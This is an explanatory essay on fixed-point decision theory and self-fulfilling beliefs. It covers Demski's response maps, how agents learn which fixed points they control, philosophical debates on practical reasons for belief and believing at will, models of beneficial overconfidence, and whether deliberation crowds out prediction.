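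This reply works for an agent whose credences are whatever it reasons with, but not for a hiker who can take a pill that makes her certain and makes her forget why she took it.

### Responses that jump

Alice, who gets her promotion only if her credence in it is below 1/2, has no fixed point, so the epistemic constraint would leave her no credence to adopt. Demski therefore requires b to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point.

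*When wishful thinking works* describes another solution, which allows the jump. On the graph of Alice's response, the chance drops from 1 to 0 at a credence of 1/2. We can fill the gap with a vertical line, so that the map returns every chance from 0 to 1 at that credence. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that return sets, where a credence is fixed if it belongs to the set the map returns for it. Since 1/2 lies between 0 and 1, it is a fixed point.

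If a tiny random error that Alice can't detect is equally likely to push her credence slightly above or below 1/2, she will be promoted half the time, so a credence of about 1/2 is accurate.

### Mixing maps

An agent that is unsure which map is right can mix several, as a Bayesian mixes hypotheses. If b₁ and b₂ have weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the mixed map is

b(p) = w₁b₁(p) + w₂b₂(p).

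A pure observer's maps are constant, and mixing them is the same as mixing ordinary probabilities. For example, if one map gives rain a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, an equal mixture gives it 0.4.

Maps can also represent partial knowledge. One map might contain only the information that a ferry has a 1/5 chance of running. Given any distribution, it sets the ferry's probability of running to 1/5 and otherwise changes the distribution as little as possible. A second map might contain only the information that the island's shop opens exactly when the ferry runs. It rules out the possibilities where only one of these happens and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

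Both maps leave one distribution unchanged, which gives a probability of 1/5 to the ferry running and the shop opening, and 4/5 to neither. That distribution is therefore a fixed point of any mixture of the two maps. It is the only fixed point as long as the agent gives some credence to both events happening and some to neither happening. The mixture combines the two pieces of information instead of averaging them, and the weights would matter only if the maps conflicted. Garrabrant calls these maps "multigrain models" because they can be detailed about some matters and leave others open.

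Demski compares the maps to the traders in logical induction, the market that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. A map pulls the agent's credences toward its predictions, as a trader moves a price. The map's weight corresponds to the trader's wealth.

### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

So far, the agent has chosen only what to believe. If it then uses its credences to choose an action in the usual way, it makes two decisions. Demski thought it would be more elegant to make just one, and suggested treating actions as self-fulfilling beliefs.

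His example is a robot with a motor that responds directly to the robot's credence that the motor will run. In the simplest design, the motor runs with a probability equal to that credence, so every credence is a fixed point. If running is worth 10 and staying still is worth 0, a credence of p has an expected utility of 10p, so the robot chooses a credence of 1 and the motor runs. In another design, the motor runs if and only if the credence is above 3/4, so the only fixed points are 0 and 1, and the robot again chooses 1.

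The same method gives the usual answer to ordinary decisions. The student deciding whether to study for her exam has an expected utility of 70 if she studies and 50 if she does not. If her credence that she will study is self-fulfilling and equals s, her expected utility is 50 + 20s, which is highest when she is certain that she will study.

A FixDT agent of this kind doesn't need a list of available actions, because its actions are whatever parts of the world respond to its credences. Demski compares a writer, whose fingers respond to what he expects them to type, with a general, whose troops respond to where he expects them to go. Observation can fit the same scheme. For example, a map may change the agent's credences according to what a camera shows. Under some further assumptions, the map's effect approaches an ordinary Bayesian update as its weight grows without limit.

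Other people can also respond to an agent's credences. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. If the other player's chance of cooperating always equals the agent's own on the agent's map, certain cooperation has an expected utility of 3 and certain refusal 1. The agent therefore cooperates, and so does another agent with the same map. Demski does not think this is much better than what evidential decision theory offers when players believe their choices are correlated. He knows of no account of how agents would learn to cooperate this way under either theory.

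### How a false map can escape correction

The scheme is of little use if a programmer has to write the correct map into the robot. Demski wants the robot to learn which parts of the world respond to its credences. He assumes for simplicity that there is a true response function, though he admits this is metaphysically questionable.

The robot sees only whether an event happens, not the chance that its credence produced, so it can't learn the function by trying out different credences and fitting a curve to those chances. It can instead judge a map by whether events turn out in the direction that the map moves its credence. Suppose the robot has a credence of 1/2 that the motor will run, and one of its maps takes this to 1/3. If the motor doesn't run, that map should gain weight.

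This way of learning can fail even when one of the agent's maps is exactly right. Suppose the founder gives half her weight to the true map, 3p² − 2p³, and half to a false map, p/2, which says that her chance is always half her credence. Her mixed map is

b(p) = ½(3p² − 2p³) + ½(p/2) = 1.5p² − p³ + 0.25p.

Setting this equal to p gives p(p² − 1.5p + 0.75) = 0. The quadratic has no real solutions, so the only fixed point is 0. The founder must be certain that she will fail, and with that credence she does fail. Both maps gave failure a probability of 1, so neither gains weight. However many companies she pitches this way, she won't find out that confidence would have got her the money.

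If the true map has weight w, the mixture has a fixed point above 0 only when w is at least 0.8. When w is 0.9, the founder's best fixed point is about 0.936. At that credence, her actual chance of success is about 0.988, while the false map gives only 0.468. If she updates the weights by Bayes' rule, one success raises the true map's weight to 0.95. But one failure, which has a little over a 1 in 100 chance, lowers it to about 0.16. Her only fixed point is then 0, and she gets no further evidence that could change her mind.

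Demski divides the problem in two. The agent can't reward a map for correctly identifying a fixed point, because at that point the map is not pulling in either direction. It also can't punish a map for wrongly ruling out a fixed point, because the agent then never tries that point. He compares the second difficulty to a weakness in futarchy, a proposal to make decisions using markets that predict the results of each option. A trader who dislikes a policy could bet heavily that it would turn out badly. If the bet stops the policy from being adopted, nobody can test the prediction, and the trader gets the money back.

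Demski considers Oesterheld's decision markets one of the best remedies for that weakness, but he has no specific proposal for combining them with FixDT. He presents the whole argument as a sketch of reasons for pessimism, not as a proof that FixDT can't learn, and invites readers to tell him if they get it to work.

### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Demski thinks an agent may still be able to learn attracting fixed points. If the founder's credence is 0.9, her chance of getting the money is 0.972, so she succeeds more often than she expects, and maps that pull her credence up toward 1 do better than maps that pull it down. Near the repelling fixed point at 1/2, her chance is farther from 1/2 than her credence is. At a credence of 0.51 her chance is 0.515, so a map that pulls her back toward 1/2 loses weight on average.

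This helps only an agent whose credence is already close to the right point. The fixed point at 1 attracts under the founder's true map, yet an equal mixture with p/2 removes it. An attracting point can also be a terrible outcome, and a repelling one can be the best available. Suppose the robot's motor runs with a chance of

f(p) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)³.

The fixed points are again 0, 1/2 and 1, but now 1/2 attracts while 0 and 1 repel. If a robot has a credence of 0.99 that its motor will run, it finds that the chance is about 0.971, and if it corrects its credence to match, the chance falls to about 0.917. The robot can learn to run its motor half the time, but not to turn it reliably on or off.

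A designer might avoid this by giving the robot what Demski calls "friendly actuators", parts whose responses make good outcomes attracting. A motor that only copied the robot's credence would not be enough, because every credence would then be a fixed point and none would attract. Demski borrows from active inference, a theory that agents act by predicting their own movements and skew those predictions toward success. The motor could likewise shift the robot's credence toward the better outcome before acting on it, so that only the best actions would be fixed points.

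He isn't satisfied with this solution, because the motor would need information about which outcomes are better. The more of this evaluation the motor did, the more the robot could learn, and the most helpful motor would make the best decision given the robot's beliefs. But FixDT was meant to replace this classical picture, in which a system forms beliefs and a separate part uses them to make decisions. The agent could skew its own credences instead, but then they would no longer satisfy the epistemic constraint.

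### Whether the learning problem matters

One commenter on Demski's post argued that every agent faces this problem. If doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would create utopia, nobody would find out, because nobody has a reason to try it. The founder who never tries being confident is in the same position. Demski agreed that the cases are similar, and said the problem counts against FixDT only in the sense that people would be happier with the theory without it.

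The comparison seems fair, but the agents differ in what they could do about their ignorance. Someone curious about the handstand can try it while expecting nothing to happen, whereas the founder cannot try out a credence of 0.9 while believing that she will fail. She would have to violate the epistemic constraint to run the experiment.

The commenter also suggested that an agent could find repelling fixed points by exploring around them. If its beliefs move outward everywhere along the edge of a region, there must be a repelling fixed point inside. The agent could try the point where it believes this fixed point is, see which way events push its beliefs, and then try a better point. Demski replied that exploration can never confirm a fixed point that the agent did not already believe in, unless the agent explores credences that are not fixed points. The commenter answered that results elsewhere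 can still change what the agent believes about an untried credence, which makes new fixed points available to try.

They also disagreed about whether a trader can keep holding the market at a repelling fixed point. Demski said such a trader makes no profit on average and eventually goes broke. The commenter countered that once the agent adopts a true fixed point, a map on which that point isn't fixed makes a wrong prediction there and is penalized.

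This disagreement may come partly from whether credit goes to profitable trades or to accurate predictions. Suppose the founder's credence is 1/2, so that a share paying $1 if she succeeds costs 50 cents. Her true chance is also 1/2, so buying or selling the share breaks even on average. A trader who spends money keeping the price there earns nothing for it, as Demski said. But the map p/2 predicts a chance of 1/4 at this credence, so a proper scoring rule would on average give it a worse score than the true map. The commenter is therefore right if the agent rewards accurate predictions and can reach a credence of 1/2, which it can't do with the equal mixture of the two maps.

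Another commenter saw little wrong with learning only attracting fixed points, and sketched how an agent could do it. The agent watches two systems, A and B, each of which can be up or down at every step. It controls one of them through its credences, and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. When its credence that the controlled system will be up is x, the chance of this is

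f(x) = ½ + ½∛(2x − 1).

The cube root makes 0 and 1 attract and 1/2 repel. The agent starts by giving equal weight to the hypothesis that it controls A and the hypothesis that it controls B. If w is its weight on controlling A, its credence x that A will be up must satisfy

x = w f(x) + (1 − w)/2.

Apart from x = ½, the solutions are x = ½ ± ½w^(3/2). The table shows the larger of these, which the agent chooses if it wants A to be up.

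| Weight on controlling A | Credence that A will be up | Chance that A is up, if the agent controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.854 |
| 0.9 | 0.927 | 0.974 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

Even at the start, A will be up about 85% of the time if the agent controls it, and 50% of the time if it doesn't, so the agent can soon tell from past steps which hypothesis is right. As the agent gives more weight to the hypothesis that it controls A, it becomes more confident about A, and this gives it more control. If we replace the cube root with a cube, so that 0 and 1 repel, the only solution for any weight below 1 is x = 1/2, so the agent has nothing to choose and learns nothing.

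The example shows that FixDT agents can sometimes learn what they control, but it relies on the cube root being extremely steep at 1/2. If the controlled system instead responds like the founder's investors, with f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, fixed points other than 1/2 appear only when w is above 2/3. An agent that starts at equal weights must then adopt a credence of 1/2 about both systems. Both behave like fair coins, so the agent never learns which one it controls, even though 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points of this response too.

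The commenter noted that any result about learning would need a version of FixDT that covers a whole sequence of decisions, which Demski's post does not give. No general theorem of this kind seems to have followed. Demski's later formal work, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), addresses a different problem, namely when agents keep their properties over time. It sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before its evidence came in.

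### Small pushes instead of a search

*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (June 2026) keeps Demski's idea that actions are self-fulfilling beliefs but rejects his way of choosing among them. To choose the best fixed point, a FixDT agent has to find all of them. Each fixed point is a state in which all the agent's beliefs are consistent with one another. The post argues that real agents' beliefs are usually consistent only locally. For example, a person might have one consistent set of beliefs about work and another about family, and the two sets might conflict.

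Its main example is a runner who has a 0.36 chance of winning a race next month if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 0.25, so her credence that she will win is 0.12. Whether she trains depends on whether she expects to. Under FixDT, if she cares only about winning, she compares every possible credence that she will train, chooses 1, and raises her chance of winning to 0.36.

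Active inference would represent her goal as an artificially high credence in winning. If she fixes that credence at 0.28, her beliefs are consistent when her credence in training is 0.75. This gets her to train more often, but the figure is arbitrary, since someone who wants to win and doesn't mind training should train for certain. If she fixes her credence in winning at 0.5, no credence in training makes her beliefs consistent, so she has to distort her beliefs about how much training helps.

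The post instead proposes applying a slight upward force, called a drive, to her credence in winning. Any credence that she will train would make itself true, so the drive can push that credence almost to 1. Her other beliefs, including those about the effects of training, barely move because evidence holds them in place. The post suggests defining a fully rational agent as the limit in which the drives become arbitrarily weak compared with the evidence. It credits a version of this idea to a researcher known as Davidad.

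The proposal is informal, and the post admits that such an agent might get stuck in a poor equilibrium because it can't jump to the best one. The founder would have this problem. If she starts at 0 and her drive adds 0.01 to her credence each time she corrects it, her credence settles at about 0.01. It rises toward 1 only if the drive adds more than about 0.096 each time, which is too much for her credences to stay close to the evidence. FixDT finds the fixed point at 1 immediately, provided she has the right map.

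### What comes first in FixDT

In FixDT, the agent starts with its map, finds the distributions that are fixed points of it, and uses its utilities to choose one. It has credences in the ordinary sense only after making this choice. If actions are self-fulfilling beliefs, the choice also determines what the agent does. Utility therefore comes before credence in the computation, but not before everything epistemic, because the map already contains the agent's views about how the world works. This fits the "simultaneous" half of Garrabrant's claim better than the "prior" half.

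The epistemic constraint also takes priority over utility. An agent may not adopt a distribution that fails this constraint, whatever it wants, and utility matters only when several distributions pass. If the map is constant, it has exactly one fixed point, so FixDT gives the same credences as an epistemology that doesn't use utility, as it should for rain in Lisbon.

The map might affect the world, because a predictor could respond to how the agent thinks its credences influence events, as well as to the credences themselves. The agent would then need a further map that takes each possible map to the one that would be correct if the agent held it, and that further map could affect the world too. Demski lists this regress as an open problem.

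An agent that learns from experience also can't finish its map before it starts choosing, because its choices affect the evidence it gets. Suppose two founders each give the true map a weight of 0.9 and the map p/2 a weight of 0.1. One wants the money, adopts a credence of 0.936 and succeeds, which raises her weight on the true map to 0.95. The other dreads success and adopts a credence of 0, where the two maps agree, so her weights never change. Both started with the same weights and updated correctly on their evidence, but their weights now differ because they wanted different things.

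## Believing something because it pays

FixDT lets an agent's desires settle what it believes, as long as the belief matches the chance it produces. Evidentialists object that desires should never settle beliefs. In the comments on *Knowledge is Freedom*, a reader posting as cousin_it raised a different objection. The commenter argued that decision theory is only for situations where outcomes depend only on people's decisions, which readers of the forum used to call "fair". If outcomes can also depend on a person's inner state, no decision theory can be optimal, because using it could itself lead to a worse outcome. Since a belief is an inner state, Garrabrant's magic case would then be outside the scope of decision theory.

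### Punishing a procedure and rewarding a belief

The commenter is right that no decision procedure does best in every world. For any procedure D, there is a possible world where a mind reader pays 0 to people who use D and 1 to everyone else. In that world, users of D get less than everyone else, whatever D recommends.

This doesn't show that D is a bad way to make decisions, because the payment has nothing to do with the decisions D leads to. A mind reader could also fine people for weighing evidence carefully, and nobody would conclude that careless people weigh it better.

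In the magic case, suppose four people believe that they can use magic. One has always believed it, one decided by tossing a coin, one took a pill, and one used FixDT. All four have magic. The mind reader's payment depends on the procedure a person uses to arrive at a credence, but access to magic depends only on the credence. A procedure that leads people who want magic to believe they can use it therefore does as well as any procedure could, and the proof that every procedure can lose does not apply.

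Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a similar distinction to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They grant that someone could design a problem to reward a bad theory. For example, the rule of picking the alphabetically first action does well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will choose, however they arrive at the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, but it would be unfair if the predictor scanned people's brains and punished anyone who followed causal decision theory.

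Taken literally, the definition excludes the magic case, because forming a belief is not behaviour in the ordinary sense. But Yudkowsky and Soares justify the definition by saying that people have a say in what they choose, but might have none in which procedure they use. If people also have a say in what they believe, a problem that rewards beliefs is as fair as one that rewards acts.

The line between outputs and procedures is not always clear. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of one particular agent. The payoffs depend only on acts, but that agent always loses because she always does what her copy does. Someone could design the same kind of game for credences. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know how to define fairness precisely enough to deal with such games. The magic case doesn't have this problem, because the rule for getting magic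 is the same for everyone and doesn't mention any particular agent or procedure.

Garrabrant did not defend the fairness of his case. The commenter thought two of his four other arguments were strong, the one about proving what one will do before deciding and the one about choosing what to think about. The commenter also agreed that deciding which theorems to prove next is a good use of decision theory. The remaining two arguments sounded to the commenter like familiar points from updateless decision theory.

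### A reason to believe and a reason to make oneself believe

Suppose someone offers you $1,000,000 to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The money might lead you to take a drug that causes the belief, but it can't lead you to the belief directly, the way counting can lead you to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Quanbeck and Worsnip, in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, use this example to explain the most common objection to practical reasons for belief. According to the objection, the money is a reason to cause yourself to have the belief, but not a reason to believe.

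The bribe and the magic case both offer something valuable in return for a belief, but only the belief in magic would be true once the person held it. The sum of 2 and 2 is 4 whatever anyone thinks, so in the bribe case the response function is 0 at every credence and the only fixed point is 0. Under FixDT, a person would therefore turn down the bribe, however large it was. Someone who took the drug would have to avoid counting to keep their false belief, while someone who came to believe in the magic could confirm it by trying it out.

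*Against the New Evidentialists* (Rinard 2015) describes an illness that is a harder case for FixDT. A patient has about a 20% chance of recovering if they believe they will survive, and about a 5% chance if they don't. Rinard thinks this is a good reason for the patient to believe they will survive, although it isn't evidence that they will. Suppose that believing it requires a credence above 1/2. Then the only fixed point is 0.05, because any credence above 1/2 is far higher than the 20% chance that results from it. Under FixDT, the patient would keep a credence of 0.05, and their chance of survival would be about 15 percentage points lower than if they believed they would survive.

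Pragmatists about belief hold that the benefits of having a belief can be reasons for it. Rinard defends a strong version, on which evidence for a claim is not in itself a reason to believe it. People should usually follow their evidence, but only because doing so usually serves their interests or other people's. On this view, Emily in Greaves's Imps case should believe that there is no child in front of her if enough good would come of it. Andrew Reisner's pragmatism is more moderate. Quanbeck and Worsnip classify it as a view on which practical and epistemic reasons are both genuine and both help determine what a person ought to believe.

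Thomas Kelly argued in 2002 that the benefits of a belief can't be reasons for it because nobody can base a belief on them. As Rinard explains his argument, if someone recognises that a consideration no longer holds but carries on as before, that consideration was not, other things being equal, the basis for what they were doing. Kelly applies this to someone who accepts Pascal's argument that believing in God has the higher expected value. This person joins a religious community, takes part in its rituals and comes to believe. If they later decide that belief has the lower expected value, their belief doesn't disappear. At most, they start trying to get rid of it. Kelly concludes that the expected value was never the basis of the belief.

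Rinard replies that many ordinary reasons fail the same test. Suppose you wear wool socks to go snowshoeing because they will keep your feet comfortable. After a few hours your feet are too hot, but you keep the socks on because changing them would mean sitting down and taking off your snowshoes. Kelly's test implies that comfort was never your reason for wearing wool, which is absurd.

An evidentialist might answer that your reason was really for putting on the socks, or for intending to wear them. But comfort leads you to put on socks only through an intention. If a reason may work through an intention, it no longer has to produce its result directly. If it must work through one, evidence is not a reason for belief, because evidentialists say that evidence produces belief without any intention. Rinard addresses reasons for intending with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will receive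 an enormous sum if she intends today to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she drinks it. The money would be a benefit of having the intention, but it can't directly produce the intention, because she knows she will have no reason to drink when tomorrow comes.

Rinard claims only that Kelly's argument gives pragmatists no reason to abandon their view, not that these replies would persuade an evidentialist. Kelly's argument is also weaker against FixDT than against Pascal's convert. If the founder who wanted her investors' money came to dread running the company, FixDT would immediately change her credence that she will get the money from 1 to 0. Her credence would therefore depend on her desires in the way Kelly's test requires. An evidentialist could deny that a state this sensitive to desire is a belief, but it would still be accurate and guide her actions, and FixDT relies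 on those features of credences.

Berker (2018) argues in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* that there are no practical reasons for belief, because of how they would have to combine with other reasons. Quanbeck and Worsnip explain the difficulty. If the practical reasons for two options are equally good, a person may take either. But if the evidence for and against a claim is equally good, Berker holds that the person must suspend judgment. It is hard to see how to weigh the two kinds of reason together when ties between them have different results.

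FixDT applies the test of accuracy first and considers utility only afterward, so it doesn't weigh the two together. Quanbeck and Worsnip defend a view with the same structure, on which practical considerations can decide between attitudes that are all epistemically permissible. They argue only that evidence sometimes permits a person either to believe something or to suspend judgment. Their view would apply to the magic case only if the evidence permitted either belief or disbelief, and they take no position on whether evidence ever does.

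### Whether anyone can believe at will

If people cannot choose their beliefs, it may be pointless to tell them that they should believe in magic. According to Joodi (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in Contemporary Epistemology*, most twentieth-century philosophers thought that people cannot believe at will. Bernard Williams argued that belief aims at truth, so a state that someone could adopt regardless of whether it was true would not be a belief. William Alston argued on psychological grounds that people lack direct control over what they believe. He concluded that they can't have duties to believe things, because people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do.

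Williams's argument does not apply to self-fulfilling beliefs, since a person who adopts one can care a great deal about whether it will be true. Reisner's example is a game in which the number on a screen depends on what the player believes it will be. If the screen shows 1 more than half the number she expects, only the belief that it will show 2 comes true. If it shows 4 divided by that number, either 2 or −2 would be a correct belief. According to Joodi, Reisner thinks the player is justified in adopting either belief without further evidence because she knows it would be true. Rick Peels describes a mind reader called Dr. Transparent, who offers a reward for forming a particular belief within a minute. Forming the belief makes it true, and Peels thinks a person who realises this can form it deliberately.

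Joodi argues that these examples fail, partly because believing something is different from committing oneself to it. An actor or a negotiator can proceed as though something were true without believing it, and the player might be doing the same. This is a reasonable doubt about what people playing the game would actually manage to do. But it doesn't count against Garrabrant's case, where a person who commits without believing gets no magic.

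Joodi also argues that a belief is justified only if the evidence for it exists when the person forms it, and that in these cases the evidence comes later. This argument fits a promise of money that will arrive next week. It is less convincing when a belief is true from the moment it exists, as in Raleigh's example of the android forming its first belief that was not built in. The android knows beforehand that the belief would be true, and once it forms the belief, it has evidence for it.

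Even if Alston is right, people can influence their beliefs indirectly, and then the usual order, in which belief comes before choice, can handle the magic case. Suppose someone who doesn't believe in magic can take a pill that lowers her utility by 5 and has a 0.9 chance of making her believe she can use magic. If having magic is worth 100, taking the pill has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, compared with 0 for not taking it. She can get all the credences in this calculation from her evidence. She is sure that she has no magic now and that she will have it if the pill works. If it does work, she will then be sure that she can use magic, and that belief will also be true.

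Garrabrant argues that a procedure that settles belief before choice could reach the belief in magic only by luck. The pill weakens this step of his argument, because the woman settles her beliefs first and then chooses an act that changes them. The argument is more persuasive for an agent that has no pill and whose credences come directly from its own reasoning, because such an agent has no separate act to choose. His claim about how to design an agent does not require that people can believe at will.

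A pill would be less reliable for Rinard's patient. If it made the patient confident of surviving, the chance of survival would still be only 20%, and a patient who remembered the figures would have good reason to lose confidence again. So the pill would also have to stop the patient from thinking about them.

### When overconfidence pays

The patient's case raises the question of whether an agent should ever give up calibration for a better outcome. The hiker has the same choice on a smaller scale. Her chance of clearing the chasm is 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is her confidence that she will clear it, so her chance is 0.5 if she is calibrated and 0.7 if she is fully confident.

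Confidence can also lead her into bad decisions. Suppose a companion offers her a side bet that pays her 1 if she clears the chasm and costs her 4 if she doesn't. She accepts if her credence is above 0.8, the point at which the bet looks fair to her. With full confidence, she accepts, certain that she will win 1. Her real chance of clearing the chasm is 0.7, so the bet's expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

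If clearing the chasm is worth V to her, full confidence gives her 0.7V − 0.5 on average, and calibration gives her 0.5V. Full confidence is therefore better only if V is more than 2.5. But she could be overconfident without being certain. At a credence of 0.8, she would still decline the bet, and her chance of clearing the chasm would be 0.62. The table compares the three credences.

| Credence | Real chance | Accepts the bet? | Average result if V = 2 | If V = 5 | If V = 10 |
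|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | No | 1.24 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.9 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

A credence of 0.8 is better for her than a calibrated one whenever she wants to get across, because it improves her jump without making her accept the bet. Full confidence is best only if V is above 6.25. These figures would change with a different bet, and someone who expects many bets at different odds can't be sure that an inflated credence won't lead her to accept a bad one.

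These results use the hiker's real chances. Full confidence looks even better to a hiker who already has it, because she expects both to clear the chasm and to win the bet, for a total of V + 1. If she used each credence to calculate its own value, certainty that things would go well would always look best, even about matters she can't affect. FixDT avoids this problem by comparing only fixed points. An agent that gives up the epistemic constraint has to compare credences by the chances they would produce before it adopts an overconfident one.

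### Confidence and performance

The economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite built a model of someone whose confidence affects both performance and decisions. Their main example in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (2004) is a lawyer who can accept or decline each case he is offered. Winning a case is worth 1, and taking it has a cost between 0 and 1 that varies from case to case. The lawyer accepts if his credence that he will win is at least as high as the cost.

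Suppose first that confidence makes no difference, so that he wins a fraction r of his cases whatever he believes. If every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a lawyer with credence p gains an average of

rp − p²/2 = r²/2 − (p − r)²/2

for each case he is offered. This is highest when p = r. A lawyer who is too confident accepts cases that cost more than they are worth, and one who isn't confident enough turns down good ones. His loss is half the squared distance between his credence and his chance, so he has the same incentive to be calibrated as someone whose credences are scored by the quadratic rule.

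Rinard could use this result to explain why people should usually be calibrated, because even someone who doesn't care about accuracy for its own sake does best by matching their credence to the chance. If that is the only reason to be calibrated, then decision theory comes before epistemology in the order of justification, even for ordinary matters like rain. But this reason applies only when being calibrated benefits the believer.

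Now suppose that confidence helps, and the lawyer's chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.2p. His calibrated credence is 0.5, with an average gain of 0.125. At a credence of p, he gains

p(0.4 + 0.2p) − p²/2 = 0.4p − 0.3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about 0.133. At that credence he wins only about 53% of his cases, so he is clearly overconfident. If he were certain of winning every case, he would gain only 0.1, less than if he were calibrated.

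Compte and Postlewaite prove that a little overconfidence always helps in the long run if confidence improves performance. If the lawyer raises his credence from 0.5 by a small amount e, he gains about 0.1e from performing better in the cases he would have taken anyway. He also takes some cases that he should have declined, but there are few of these, and he loses little on each because their costs are only just above his chance of winning. These mistakes lose him about 0.32e² in total, which is much smaller than 0.1e when e is small. If his confidence rises by more, he can lose more from the mistakes than he gains from performing better.

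The lawyer in the model becomes overconfident without deciding to, because he puts some of his defeats down to unusual circumstances and leaves them out when he thinks about his record. To reach a credence of 2/3 in the example above, he would have to leave out three defeats in every seven. Compte and Postlewaite cite a survey of American federal magistrate judges as one sign that people overrate themselves. About 56% of the judges placed themselves in the quarter whose decisions higher courts overturned least often, and another 32% in the next quarter. There is weaker evidence for the model's assumption that a person's record of success affects later performance. Compte and Postlewaite acknowledge that only about half of the studies they review on mood and performance support it.

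Compte and Postlewaite also discuss whether a rational person could keep up the illusion, and compare it to setting a watch ahead to avoid being late. The trick may work once or twice, but then the person remembers that the watch is wrong. They think the bias can last longer when the person didn't choose it and the feedback is unclear, as when a speaker has to interpret a quiet audience. Their model therefore shows that a person can be better off overconfident, but not that anyone could become overconfident by following a decision rule. It also covers only long-run results, so someone who is still learning how good they are might do better or worse with the bias.

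### Forecasts that are wrong on purpose

Demski considers deliberate bias in an example about a news network that forecasts bank runs, in which frightened customers all try to withdraw their money at once. The forecasts can cause or prevent runs. At first, the network follows the two constraints of FixDT, choosing the accurate forecast that leads to the fewest runs. But it finds about 5% more runs than it forecasts, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the number of runs keeps rising.

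The executives then ask the reporters to publish figures 10% below their honest forecasts, which could help. Suppose each week's honest forecast is the previous week's total, and the actual number of runs is always 5% higher than the published figure. If the network starts at 100 runs a week and publishes honest forecasts, the total rises to about 163 after ten weeks. Publishing 10% less multiplies the total by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each week, so it falls to about 57 over the same period.

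Demski objects that under this policy the published figures are no longer probabilities in any useful sense, because the network has stopped trying to make them match what happens. Demski's second objection is that viewers who learn about the policy can correct for it. If they all reverse the 10% cut before deciding whether to withdraw their money, the number of runs goes back to growing by 5% a week.

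A person who inflates her own confidence is in the position of both the network and its viewers. Compte and Postlewaite consider people who know that they overrate themselves and adjust their expectations downward. They think the adjustment itself would reduce these people's confidence, and so their performance, which is a drawback of correcting for the whole bias. This holds only if performance depends partly on the corrected belief. If it depended only on the uncorrected one, a person could use the inflated figure to steady her nerves and the corrected figure to decide which bets to accept.

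So the value of a deliberate bias depends on which figure affects the outcome. If the hiker tells herself that her chance is 0.8 and her nerves respond to that, she clears the chasm 62% of the time, and she can use 62% when she considers the side bet. But if her nerves respond to what she really expects, she starts to lose the advantage as soon as she corrects the figure.

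## Beliefs about one's own actions

Beliefs about what one will do are probably the most common self-affecting beliefs. Someone who expects to get up early sets an alarm, which makes her more likely to get up early. Belief and action are even more closely connected when a person is making up her mind, because deciding to do something normally brings the belief that one will do it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. In both cases you expect to lose, but only the prediction needs evidence, such as your opponent's record.

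If every decision involves a belief of this kind, Garrabrant's magic case is less unusual than it seems. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is still deciding can have a credence about what she will do, and whether that credence must follow her evidence.

### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should not include credences about the options themselves. According to Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), one of his arguments was that the agent doesn't need these credences to decide. On this argument, the student deciding whether to study for her exam needs credences about passing, but none about whether she will study. She only has to find the option she likes best and take it, however likely she was to take it.

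Spohn also argued that bets can't measure such credences. In an example from *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016), Tamsin is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Suppose staying up is worth 10 to her and going to bed is worth 6. She would refuse a ticket that costs 1 and pays 4 if she goes to bed, because buying it and going to bed would be worth 6 + 3 = 9, less than the 10 she gets by staying up without it. A bettor who had no control over the outcome would refuse this ticket only if her credence were below 1/4. But if a ticket costs 90 and pays 99, Tamsin buys it and goes to bed, because that is worth 6 + 9 = 15. A bettor without control would buy it only if her credence were above 10/11. No single credence fits both of Tamsin's choices, because they depend on how much she can gain and not on the odds.

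Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that the bets fail as a measurement because they change what they are supposed to measure. Before anyone offers the second ticket, Tamsin may think she is unlikely to go to bed. The offer makes it likely, but that doesn't show that she had no credence beforehand. Rabinowicz added that Spohn's argument would also rule out credences about one's future choices, since a large enough bet can change those too.

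Isaac Levi, who gave the dispute its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", had a different worry. The version of his argument that he defends against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) applies to Tamsin as follows.

1. Tamsin prefers to stay up. She would pay any price up to 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if she stays up, because she can buy it and then stay up.
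2. If her credence equals the highest price she would pay, she is certain that she will stay up.
3. If she is certain that she will stay up, going to bed is not a serious possibility for her, so it isn't one of her options.
4. In general, an agent's only options are then the ones she ranks best, and the rules of rational choice never rule anything out.

Levi doesn't claim this conclusion is contradictory. But he thinks a theory of choice should sometimes imply that people shouldn't do something they could do, so he gives up the assumption that Tamsin has credences about her options. He allows that she could attach numbers to her options, but thinks the numbers are useless for deliberation. He doesn't object to credences about acts she isn't currently choosing between.

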